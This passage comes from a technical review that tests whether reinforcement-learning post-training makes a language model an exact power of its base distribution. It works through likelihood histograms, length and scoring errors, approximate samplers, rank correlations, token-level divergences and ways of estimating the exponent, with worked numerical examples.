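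Both tuned models have total probabilities of 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 at the three likelihood levels, so their histograms are identical, and both give a slope of exactly 1. But the model that is a power of the base is right half the time, like the base model, and the other is right 95% of the time. This test couldn't distinguish them with any number of samples, so a researcher would have to look at the tuned model's probabilities for individual outputs, or at least check which outputs at each level are correct.

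### Errors in scoring and sampling

The power distribution depends on an output's total log-likelihood, but both published comparisons averaged it over tokens, which can rank outputs differently. For example, a 200-token answer averaging −0.30 nats per token totals −60, while a 600-token answer averaging −0.15 totals −90. The longer answer has the higher average, but the base model is about 10^13 times as likely to generate the shorter one.

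Answer length matters in Karan and Du's comparison because answers averaged 600 tokens for the base model, 671 for GRPO and 679 for the sampler. If the base answers averaged −0.20 nats per token and the GRPO answers −0.19, the GRPO answers would look more likely on the plot. But a typical complete GRPO answer would total about −127 nats and a typical base answer about −120, so the GRPO answer would be less likely overall.

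In other experiments, the lengths differ far more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the base and tuned models on 120 AIME problems. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the tuned model's 6,504. The base model would have to assign the longer answers an average log-probability per token about half as far below zero for them to be equally likely in total. The average could therefore rise considerably while the total fell.

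Small changes per token also build up over a long task. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal over many steps. The tuned model's individual actions remained plausible under the base model when measured per token. The study compares complete runs by adding up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities over all steps. A difference of 0.05 nats per token would hardly show on a histogram of per-token averages, but it adds up to 100 nats over 2,000 tokens.

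One way to handle length is to compare only outputs of equal length. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) defines a separate power distribution for each length, with its own normaliser. Claiming that the trained model matches these distributions is weaker than the strict claim, because it leaves open how training changes the balance between short and long outputs.

Pooling prompts can hide the slope here too. Suppose training produces an exact power with α = 1.1 on two prompts, an easy one with base log-likelihoods around −30 and a hard one with base log-likelihoods around −200. Within each prompt, the log-ratio has a slope of 0.1. But each prompt contributes as many outputs from the trained model as from the base model, so the log-ratio is near zero both around −30 and around −200. A single line through the pooled data would be almost flat. Histograms like Karan and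 Du's, which combine 500 problems, therefore cannot provide the slope.

The base model must also score each output after exactly the prompt that produced it. Chat models usually receive prompts inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and a base model may assign quite different probabilities to the same output with and without the template. Yue and colleagues avoided this mismatch by giving both models the same prompt, without worked examples.

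Even with the same prompt, the two models' outputs can differ in format. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that their tuned model consistently opened with "Alright", whereas their base model often started calculating at once or continued the chat template. If a base model gave such an opening a probability of 0.001, that first word would lower the base model's log-probability of every tuned output by 6.9 nats, however good the reasoning after it.

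The strict claim also concerns the models' full distributions, but researchers often sample from altered ones. Yue and colleagues' standard settings were a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95. Base samples drawn this way are usually more likely than the base model's ordinary samples, which shifts the reference histogram toward higher likelihoods. Length limits cause a similar problem because they leave some outputs incomplete, cut off before the end marker.

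Talwar and colleagues generated outputs with one program and scored them with another, and found that rounding made the log-probabilities differ by up to 0.15 nats per token. Over 600 tokens, errors of that size would add up to about 4 nats if they were independent, or 90 nats if they all had the same sign. Scoring both sets of outputs with the same program removes most of this risk.

### Do the reference samples follow the power?

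Karan and Du could not draw directly from the power distribution, so they used a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which revises a draft through repeated random changes. The method writes the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, and Karan and Du had it take ten revision steps after each block. In each step, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps either the old or the new version. The chance of keeping the new version depends on how likely each version is under the power distribution and how likely the method was to propose each. The method would converge to the power distribution if it took unlimited steps.

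Talwar and colleagues tested whether such methods get close in practice. They ran the MCMC method for 400 steps and compared it with a simple hill climber that considers only the likelihoods of the two versions. As α increased, the two methods behaved more alike, and the MCMC chains got stuck at likely answers.

Talwar and colleagues found related failures in two newer methods. Ji and colleagues' sampler estimates the lookahead factor by averaging over trial continuations. The terms in the average can differ by hundreds of nats, so the most likely continuation determines almost the whole result. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many candidate answers in parallel. It weights each candidate to correct for the difference between how the candidate was generated and the power distribution, and periodically replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones.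 When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 candidates, the effective sample size (roughly, the number of candidates with a meaningful weight) dropped to about eight within 64 tokens. By the end, all the candidates descended from only six distinct openings.

Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, obtained better effective sample sizes from a closely related sampler, which they used to train models towards the power distribution. With 16 candidates, the effective sample size stayed between 39% and 64% of the total during training. They attribute this to generating the candidates at a temperature of 1/α. At an ordinary temperature, chance alone made the log-weights of two candidates differ by about 37 nats over 64 tokens, and one candidate received all the weight.

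A high effective sample size is only partly reassuring, because it can stay high when many candidates are near-copies of each other, and it doesn't account for likely answers that no candidate has reached. Potraghloo and colleagues also use it to estimate the distance to the power distribution as −log(ESS/N), where ESS is the effective sample size and N is the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, this estimate can't exceed log 16, or about 2.8 nats, however large the true distance is. Their sampler also deliberately departs from the exact power distribution by lowering the weights of candidates that have already finished, so that stopping early brings no advantage.

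To find out where the accuracy gains came from, Talwar and colleagues built a cruder method without correct weighting. It writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500, it scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for *Power-SMC*, and the two methods tied at 76.9% with the model's instruction-tuned version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the cruder method was 1.5 to 3.2 points worse on all three models they tested. For mathematics, at least, most of the benefit seems to come from selecting likely text, which does not require sampling from the power distribution.

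This undermines the comparison in Karan and Du's plot. GRPO's answers clustered more tightly than the output of a particular search procedure run for a limited time, but where the true power distribution with α = 4 would fall on the plot is unknown.

### Training a model to match the power

Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match the power distribution instead of using a sampler. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses the log-likelihood reward, for which the power distribution is the optimum of KL-regularised RL. For each question, the model writes 32 answers, and training compares each answer's score with the average of the others. The model samples at a temperature of 1/α from the start, which supplies the token-level part of the power distribution, so the small set of added weights has to learn only the lookahead factor. They raised the exponent from 1.5 to 2, 3 and then 4, training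 for 200 steps at each.

An explicit model has the advantage that its probabilities are available. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the tuned model to the power distribution, minus log Z. At a fixed exponent, log Z is constant, so when the loss falls, the divergence falls by the same amount. But log Z is unknown, so the loss doesn't show how far the model still is from the power distribution.

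On one MATH500 question, the outputs of the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more likely under the original model as α rose from 1.5 to 2 to 4, as they should. *Power-SMC* produced almost the same narrow band of likelihoods at all three values. A rising average is a weak check. A stricter one would test whether the log-ratio of the histograms for α = 2 and α = 1.5 is a line with a slope of 0.5.

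The accuracies, shown in the table below as percentages of correct answers, were mixed. Best-of-N means generating several low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. All methods except ordinary sampling use α = 4 or the matching temperature of 0.25. Two of the three starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Best-of-N | Power-RLOO |
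|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 67.2 | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 32.2 | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 29.2 |

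Power-RLOO performed best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but on Phi-3.5-mini it trailed *Power-SMC* by three points in mathematics and made almost no difference in science. Talwar and colleagues used a single random seed. With one answer per question, the standard error would be roughly 2 points on MATH500 and 3.5 on GPQA Diamond, so several of these differences could be noise.

On the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed into very short outputs, which the power distribution should favour. For example, a base model might have e^120 equally likely long solutions, each with a log-likelihood of −120, and one short reply with a log-likelihood of −10. Under the base model, the long solutions together have nearly all the probability because there are so many of them. With α = 4, each long solution has a weight of e^−480, or e^−360 for all of them together, while the short reply has a weight of e^−40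 and so gets practically all the probability. The approximate samplers avoid such short outputs only because they never get close enough to the power distribution.

The collapse is also evidence that GRPO did not turn Karan and Du's model into the fourth power of the pretrained model. We might expect such a power to give very short answers, but GRPO made the model's answers slightly longer. The comparison is indirect because the collapse occurred in the general Qwen model, while Karan and Du used the mathematics version.

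### Equal accuracy without equal distributions

Accuracy is the total probability of correct answers, averaged over problems, so it stays the same when any amount of probability moves from one correct answer to another, or from one wrong answer to another. RL and power sampling can therefore have similar accuracies without doing the same thing, although similar accuracies are sometimes taken as a sign that they do. On MATH500, Karan and Du report an accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B of 0.496 with ordinary sampling, 0.690 at low temperature, 0.748 with power sampling and 0.785 after GRPO.

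Their own results show such a difference between power sampling and GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate when each method gave one answer per problem, but with several attempts, power sampling solved more problems and GRPO soon stopped improving. On other tasks, even the single-answer accuracies differed widely. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling passed 73% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Without power sampling, the model passed 21% before training and 13% after GRPO training on mathematics.

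The near-match in mathematics also depends on the setup. Mittal and colleagues found that sampling methods could compete with RL on models with about 3 billion parameters, but that training a model to maximise its base likelihood was highly unstable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues reran the MCMC method with α = 4 on three other base models and compared it with their own RL-trained versions. On MATH500, MCMC scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary low-temperature sampling but 10 to 11 points lower than RL. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain, and RL led by 6 to 14 points. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a search for high likelihood can favour it even when it leads to no answer.

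## Does training keep the base model's ranking of outputs?

Likelihood histograms and accuracy figures add up the probabilities of many outputs, so they don't show what training did to individual ones. That requires the tuned model's own probability for each output. The simplest comparison uses only how the two models rank the outputs. If the tuned model is a power of the base, both must rank any set of complete outputs to the same prompt in the same order.

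### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Two coefficients are in common use. Kendall's τ (tau) looks at every pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if both models give the same member the higher probability, and discordant if they disagree. τ is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. Spearman's ρ (rho) replaces each log-likelihood with its rank and takes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

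ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outputs and d is the difference between an output's two ranks. Both coefficients are 1 for identical orders, −1 for a complete reversal and close to 0 for unrelated rankings.

In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C had base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one tuned model changed these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. B overtook A, so one of the three pairs is discordant and τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. The rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 0.5.

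If the post-trained distribution is an exact power of the base distribution with a positive exponent, the two rank every pair of outputs to a prompt in the same order, because log Z is the same for all of those outputs. Both coefficients are then exactly 1. The same holds for any other rule, including a curved one, in which log q rises with log p. A single reliable reversal therefore refutes every monotone version of the sharpening hypothesis for that prompt, including the power.

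A correlation of 1 establishes much less, because powers that flatten the distribution and monotone relations that are not powers also score 1.

Training on correctness can change the order of correct outputs relative to wrong ones, but it preserves the order within each group at the optimum, because outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a prompt has 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs, their base likelihoods are unrelated to correctness, and training ranks every correct output above every wrong one. About a quarter of all pairs change order, so τ is about 0.5 overall, but it is still 1 within each group. τ is therefore worth calculating within each group as well as across both.

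### How to run the test

A test on real models could go as follows:

1. Take one prompt and sample, say, 50 complete outputs from each model at a temperature of 1, with top-k and top-p sampling switched off. Remove duplicates.
2. Compute the sequence log-likelihood of all 100 outputs under both models, using the same program and the same prompt template, and including the end marker.
3. Calculate τ or ρ for this prompt alone.
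4. Repeat for many prompts and average the coefficients. Resampling the prompts gives a margin of error.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also estimates correlations within each prompt before averaging, but it studies a different question, how an output's length relates to its entropy. It uses Spearman and Kendall correlations and gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they share.

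A true power of the base distribution has a coefficient of 1 on any sample, so the choice of outputs cannot make it fail the test. When the coefficient is below 1, its size depends heavily on the sample. Pooling outputs from both models can lower it, because each model's samples are mostly outputs that the model favours. If the models differ a lot, the pool contains two clusters, and each model ranks its own cluster higher. Reporting the coefficient separately for each model's samples shows this effect.

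### What distorts the correlation

The worst mistake is to compute one rank correlation across all prompts. Both models give lower likelihoods to long answers to hard questions than to short answers to easy ones, so the correlation can be high even if training scrambled the order within every prompt. Suppose ten prompts have ten outputs each, the prompts' likelihood ranges do not overlap, and training reverses the order within each prompt. The correlation within each prompt is −1, but pooling all 100 outputs gives a ρ of 0.98 and a τ of 0.82, because 91% of the pairs compare outputs to different prompts.

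Pooled correlations also depend on which prompts are included. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) correlates log-probability with correctness across the prompts in each dataset and finds that the strength and direction of the correlation vary by dataset. The correlation is sometimes negative for base models and mostly positive for post-trained models.

Length can inflate the coefficient within a single prompt too. If answers to one question range from 200 to 1,000 tokens and average about −0.2 nats per token, their log-likelihoods run from −40 to −200 under almost any competent model. Two models will then rank most pairs the same way because one answer is longer. Comparing answers of similar length removes most of this effect.

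Dividing by length is a less satisfactory solution. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models gave a higher likelihood to the answer people preferred. Four models tuned on preferences did so 40% to 42% of the time using total log-likelihoods and 53% to 54% using averages per token, so whether they seemed to agree with people more often than not depended on the score. They also point out that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalised likelihood, which makes rankings based on it hard to interpret.

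A sample from the tuned model alone has the opposite problem. Karan and Du's GRPO answers clustered in a narrow band of base likelihoods, where even small departures from a power can scramble the order. Suppose log q is 1.1 times log p plus a residual with a standard deviation of 5 nats. If the outputs' base log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the ordinary correlation between log p and log q is 0.91. If that standard deviation is only 2 nats, the correlation drops to 0.40, although the relation between the models is the same. The rank coefficients fall similarly.

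Finally, rounding can swap the order of outputs with nearly equal likelihoods. Given the rounding errors that Talwar and colleagues found, a reversal between two 600-token answers 2 nats apart is weak evidence that training changed their ranking. A reversal is reliable only if one answer is much likelier under the base model and the other is much likelier under the tuned model, perhaps by 20 nats in each case. Scoring the same outputs twice under one model, with different batch sizes or numerical precision, shows how much noise alone lowers the coefficient.

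### What happens to complete outputs

Two searches of the research literature found no published Spearman or Kendall coefficient comparing the rankings of complete outputs for the same prompt before and after training. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist.

The closest measurement found comes from a recommendation system. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict which product a shopper will choose next. Each complete output is a product's three-token code. The base is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the tuned model is the same model after GRPO, which sampled 16 products per shopper and rewarded the one the shopper chose.

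The catalogues contain between 3,459 and 18,357 products, few enough to score every product for every shopper without sampling. For each shopper, the researchers recorded the exact rank of the chosen product before and after GRPO. The table shows the results for office products, averaged over three training runs.

| Rank before GRPO | Median rank before | Median rank after | Share that lost rank |
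|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| 2–10 | 4 | 3 | 42% |
| 11–50 | 26 | 44 | 62% |
| 51–100 | 72 | 136 | 64% |
| 101–200 | 146 | 262 | 65% |
| 201–500 | 326 | 497 | 63% |
| Above 500 | 1,573 | 1,563 | 44% |

Raising the fine-tuned model's distribution to a power would leave every rank unchanged. Yet this model had sharpened a great deal by another common measure, the average entropy of its distribution over products, which fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that sharpening cannot explain the change in order, because no monotone transformation of the scores can alter a rank.

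Random swaps between near-ties probably don't explain the reordering. The chosen product was among the model's top 500 for 52.8% of shoppers before GRPO and for 47.7% afterwards, and the fall was statistically significant in all three runs. On the five datasets, 14% to 22% of the chosen products that had been in the top 500 dropped out. The reordering was milder among industrial products ranked 11 to 500, where only 54% to 57% of the chosen ones lost rank.

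The reward alone would not have caused this damage. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that at the exact optimum, one product can overtake another only if the shopper is truly more likely to choose it. In practice, training uses a single recorded choice and pushes down the other products in the sample, even though similar shoppers later choose many of them. When the researchers kept only the upward updates, the losses in the top 500 disappeared, but so did the gains at the top of the list. With only the downward updates, the share of chosen products in the top 500 fell by 19 to 21 points. Like GRPO's rank bias in theorem proving, the reordering depends on the training procedure.

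This is strong evidence against monotone sharpening for that model, but its outputs are very unlike a page of mathematical reasoning. The measurement also tracks one product per shopper, so it doesn't give a correlation over the whole catalogue. The penalties on plausible alternatives matter more here than in mathematics, where a rejected answer is usually wrong for everyone.

Older work on preferences suggests that training may reverse the base model's ranking of fewer pairs than the optimum of its objective would. Chen, Malladi and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. DPO's optimum is the same kind of reward tilt as in KL-regularised RL. If three quarters of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the optimum raises that answer's log-probability by 11 nats relative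 to the other, enough to reverse the ranking in most cases where the base model slightly favours the other answer.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and stopped at the lowest validation loss. By then, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The researchers also show mathematically why large gaps are hard to reverse. With β at 0.1, if the starting model favours the rejected answer by 10 nats, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the order changes. For a gap of 50 nats, it has to fall to 0.007.

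If the gaps between outputs are tens of nats wide, the rank correlation could stay high even if training shifted log-probabilities by a few nats according to correctness, style or anything else. A correlation of 0.95 would therefore be weak evidence that the trained model is a power of its base distribution, but a few large reversals in the ranking would be enough to rule that out.

### What happens to individual tokens

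There is much more evidence about single tokens, because a model computes the probability of every possible next token in one pass. The usual method is to take an output from the tuned model, give both models the text before each token, and compare their predictions for that token.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a way to classify token positions by how the base model ranks the token a tuned model chooses. Tuned models answered 1,000 instructions, always choosing the most probable token. A position is "unshifted" if the base model also ranks that token first, "marginal" if it ranks it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks it lower.

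With Llama-2-7b as the base and its chat version as the tuned model, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly above the range of 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues give for three pairs of models of this size. Most shifted tokens were style words, such as "Thank" and "However", or the beginnings of refusals. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and then shrank. Lin and colleagues argued from this that tuning mainly teaches a base model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining.

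Those models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in one case followed by RL from human feedback, so the results do not isolate RL. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, separated the effects of fine-tuning and RL by training versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. They fine-tuned one version on correct solutions written by a larger model and trained another using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The tokens the GRPO model generated differed in rank from the base model by an average of 0.98 places, compared with 10.6 for a fine-tuned version. The KL divergence on mathematics problems was 0.084 for GRPO and 0.372 for fine-tuning.

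The comparison is slightly uneven, because Huan and colleagues measured each model on its own outputs, so the base model was predicting different texts in each case. The fine-tuned model had also learned to imitate another model's writing. Nothing in that objective ties it to the base model's ranking, whereas GRPO trains on text the model itself generated. A few very unlikely tokens can also raise an average rank a lot.

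*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined RLVR in more detail. Its main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which it compared with two tuned versions. One was SimpleRL, trained with GRPO. The other was DAPO, trained with a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in a single update. At each position in the tuned models' answers to AIME 2024 problems, the paper measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and tuned models' next-token distributions. This is a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

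The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. At positions where it exceeded 0.1, the tuned model's first choice matched the base model's about 30% of the time. The tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions were tokens with a base probability below 0.01.

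To find out how much these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote the answer, but the tuned model supplied the next token wherever the two models diverged beyond a set threshold. The researchers also ran the experiment with the models' roles reversed. The table gives the AIME 2024 results, counting only substitutions that changed a token.

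| Tuned model | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Writer's accuracy alone | Accuracy with substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Tuned | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Tuned | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Changing fewer than 40 tokens was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to SimpleRL's, and changing about 30 was enough to undo the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were substituted, so the gains did not depend on a single token. On AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, above SimpleRL's own 12.7%.

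Meng and colleagues say the better solutions were already accessible to the base model. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the procedure needed the tuned model at every step, both to identify the divergent positions and to choose the tokens there. The experiment does show that two models can agree on nearly every token and still generate very different sets of complete answers.

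### A power can reorder tokens

The next-token rule of a power distribution shows why agreement between these token rankings doesn't support the strict claim and why reversals don't count against it.

Let s be the text written so far, v a candidate for the next token and c a continuation that completes the output. Leaving out the prompt, the base probability of the complete output is p(s) p(v | s) p(c | s, v). Under the power distribution, its weight is this product raised to the power α. To find the total weight of token v, add up the weights of all outputs that begin with s followed by v:

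p(s)^α p(v | s)^α Σ_c p(c | s, v)^α

The first factor is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. That leaves

q(v | s) = p(v | s)^α L(v) / Σ_v′ p(v′ | s)^α L(v′)

where L(v) is the lookahead factor, the sum of p(c | s, v)^α over all continuations. Ji and colleagues prove this as a theorem and rewrite L(v) as the average of p(c | s, v)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model.

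For two candidate tokens, the rule gives

log q(v | s) − log q(v′ | s) = α [log p(v | s) − log p(v′ | s)] + log L(v) − log L(v′)

The first term on the right keeps the base model's preference and enlarges it when α is above 1, but the difference in lookahead factors can outweigh it. Suppose the base model gives v a probability of 0.6 and v′ a probability of 0.3, and the continuations after each token are equally likely. With α = 4, v′ overtakes v if v has more than about 2.5 times as many continuations as v′. With α = 1.1, v must have about 2,000 times as many before v′ overtakes it. A factor of 2,000 is only 7.6 nats, which is small for a 600-token answer whose log-likelihood is around −120.

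A model that is an exact power of its base can therefore rank a different token first at many positions while keeping every pair of complete outputs in the same order. The shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues found and the reversals in *Sparse but Critical* are thus consistent with the power claim. Larger changes near the beginning of an answer are not evidence for or against the claim. A power can produce them because the lookahead factor has more of the answer left to account for, but a newly learned opening phrase would look the same.

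Agreement between token rankings is just as inconclusive. Lowering the token-level temperature doesn't change the order of candidate tokens at any step, but in Ji and colleagues' example of planning and guessing, it moved the planned correct answer from first to last among three complete outputs (τ = −0.33). Small differences in token probabilities can also add up to a large difference over a whole answer without changing any token's rank.

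Sparse changes at decisive tokens are equally consistent with a reward for correctness. By the same derivation, the reward tilt multiplies p(v | s), with no exponent, by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. When β is very small, this factor is proportional to the base model's chance of reaching a correct answer after v. Both a power and a correctness reward therefore change the distribution most where the choice of token greatly affects what can follow.

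The two explanations differ at positions where every candidate token is equally likely to lead to a correct answer. A correctness reward leaves the token probabilities there unchanged, while a power with α above 1 sharpens them if their lookahead factors are also equal. Published measures of divergence may be too coarse to detect this difference. With α = 4, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would become about 0.83 and 0.17, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those distributions is only 0.035, well below the 0.1 that Meng and colleagues used as the threshold for high divergence.

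Token rankings can test the strict claim directly at the end of an output. If two candidate tokens are each followed by a continuation that has probability 1 under the base model, such as a closing bracket and the end marker, both lookahead factors are 1, so an exact power must keep the two tokens in the same order. A researcher could give the base and post-trained models the same worked solution up to its final answer and compare their probabilities for the possible answers. A reliable reversal would refute the strict claim, because each candidate token leads to exactly one complete output, so ranking the tokens also ranks the outputs.

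## How is the exponent estimated?

Researchers can estimate the exponent, α, by finding the power of the base distribution that is closest to the tuned model's distribution, or by fitting a straight line to the two models' log-probabilities. Both methods recover α when the tuned model is an exact power of the base, but they can give quite different estimates when it is not. A rank correlation cannot distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from one of 4, because it ignores how far apart the outputs' probabilities are.

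For a single prompt, let q be the tuned model's distribution and p_α the base distribution p raised to the power α and normalized, so p₁ is the base distribution. As before, log p_α(y) = α log p(y) − log Z(α).

### Matching the average log-likelihood

The KL divergence from q to p_α averages log q − log p_α over outputs sampled from q:

KL(q ‖ p_α) = E_q[log q(y)] − α E_q[log p(y)] + log Z(α)

The first term does not depend on α. The derivative of log Z(α) is the average of log p under p_α, so the derivative of the whole expression is

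E_{p_α}[log p(y)] − E_q[log p(y)]

This is zero when the two averages are equal. So at the best exponent, α*, outputs of the power distribution are on average as likely under the base model as the tuned model's outputs. The average under p_α rises with α unless all outputs are equally likely, so only one exponent can match, and a simple search will find it. α* is below 1 if the tuned outputs are less likely on average than the base model's own, and infinite if the tuned model always gives the base model's single most likely output.

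This method of finding α* requires samples from the tuned model and scores from the base model, but not the tuned model's probabilities. For targets that can't be evaluated directly, *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same result, that the closest member of the family is the one whose averages match the target's.

The powers of p form what statisticians call an exponential family, a set of distributions made by multiplying a base distribution by the exponential of a parameter times some fixed quantity. Here the quantity is log p and the parameter is α − 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the main properties of such families from one subtraction. For powers of p, the subtraction is

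KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ p_α) = (α − 1) E_q[log p(y)] − log Z(α)

Replacing q with p_α itself makes the second divergence zero and gives

KL(p_α ‖ p) = (α − 1) E_{p_α}[log p(y)] − log Z(α)

At α*, the two averages of log p are equal, so the right-hand sides are equal too. It follows that

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_α*) + KL(p_α* ‖ p)

The total change from training, measured in nats, thus splits exactly into a part that the best power reproduces and a part that it misses. The explained share is KL(p_α* ‖ p) divided by KL(q ‖ p). It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if the tuned model is an exact power. Shen and colleagues use a similar ratio with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does not split exactly, so their ratio can fall below zero.

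The exponent is evidence for the power claim only when combined with the explained share. *A Tractable Pseudo-Metric on Non-Parametric Exponential Statistical Manifolds via SPD Geometry* (2026) points out that this kind of fit depends on q only through the matched averages. So any two tuned models whose outputs have the same average base log-likelihood get the same α*, even if one is an exact power of the base and the other has reordered half its answers. Unlike the exponent, the explained share requires the tuned model's own probabilities.

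### Fitting a straight line

The other method uses the centred log-probabilities from the chess study. For each output to a prompt, let x be log p minus its average over the outputs being compared, and let y be log q minus its average over the same outputs. For an exact power, y = αx. The least-squares slope of a line through the origin, and its fit, are

β = Σxy / Σx²

R² = 1 − Σ(y − βx)² / Σy²

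An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line.

The slope β equals a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of outputs. A pair's slope is its difference in log q divided by its difference in log p, and its weight is the square of its difference in log p. A pair 20 nats apart in log p therefore counts 100 times as much as a pair 2 nats apart, however rarely either model generates those outputs.

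The KL criterion instead weights outputs by how often the tuned model generates them. An output with a tuned probability of one in a million hardly affects α*, but it can dominate the regression if its base log-probability is far from the others. If the tuned model is an exact power of its base, all the pairs have the same slope, so the weights make no difference. If the two estimates differ by more than their sampling error, the tuned model is not a power of its base.

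### An example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Squaring and renormalising these gives 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. The tuned model has the same probabilities for A and D, but 0.062 for B and 0.247 for C.

| Answer | p | q | log p | log q | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.685 | −0.693 | −0.378 | 1.004 | 2.009 |
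| B | 0.30 | 0.062 | −1.204 | −2.786 | 0.494 | −0.399 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.247 | −1.897 | −1.400 | −0.200 | 0.987 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.007 | −2.996 | −4.984 | −1.298 | −2.596 |

Spearman's ρ is 0.8 because only two neighbours have swapped ranks. For the regression, Σxy is 4.99 and Σx² is 2.98, so the slope is 1.68. R² is 0.70. The tuned model therefore appears to be roughly a power of its base, with some noise.

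The KL fit, by contrast, gives an exponent of 1.34. At that exponent, the power's answers have the same average base log-likelihood as the tuned model's, −1.037, compared with −1.142 for the base model's own answers. The fitted power gives the four answers probabilities of 0.572, 0.288, 0.114 and 0.026. The divergence from q to the base is 0.227 nats, and the power accounts for only 0.017 of that, or about 7%. Training has therefore changed the distribution a good deal, but almost none of the change is sharpening. The exponent of 2 used to construct q fits worse than the unchanged base, with a divergence of 0.256 nats.

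Swapping C and D instead of B and C gives the same rank correlation but reverses which estimate is closer to 2:

| Tuned model | Spearman's ρ | Slope β | R² | KL exponent α* | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p squared | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| p squared, B and C swapped | 0.8 | 1.68 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 7% |
| p squared, C and D swapped | 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 1.64 | 31% |

Answer D accounts for 57% of Σx², so moving it distorts the regression most. In the tuned model with B and C swapped, D has less than 1% of the probability and barely affects the KL fit, while raising C from 0.06 to 0.25 affects it a lot.

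The estimates can agree even when the tuned model is not a power of its base. The earlier comparison of likelihood histograms included a tuned model that was right 95% of the time, with correct answers 19 times as likely as wrong ones at each of three likelihood levels. Its slope and its KL exponent are both exactly 2, but its R² is only 0.21 and its explained share is 10%, because neither exponent reflects the gap between correct and wrong answers that are equally likely under the base model. A reported exponent should therefore be accompanied by a measure of fit.

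### Other criteria give other exponents

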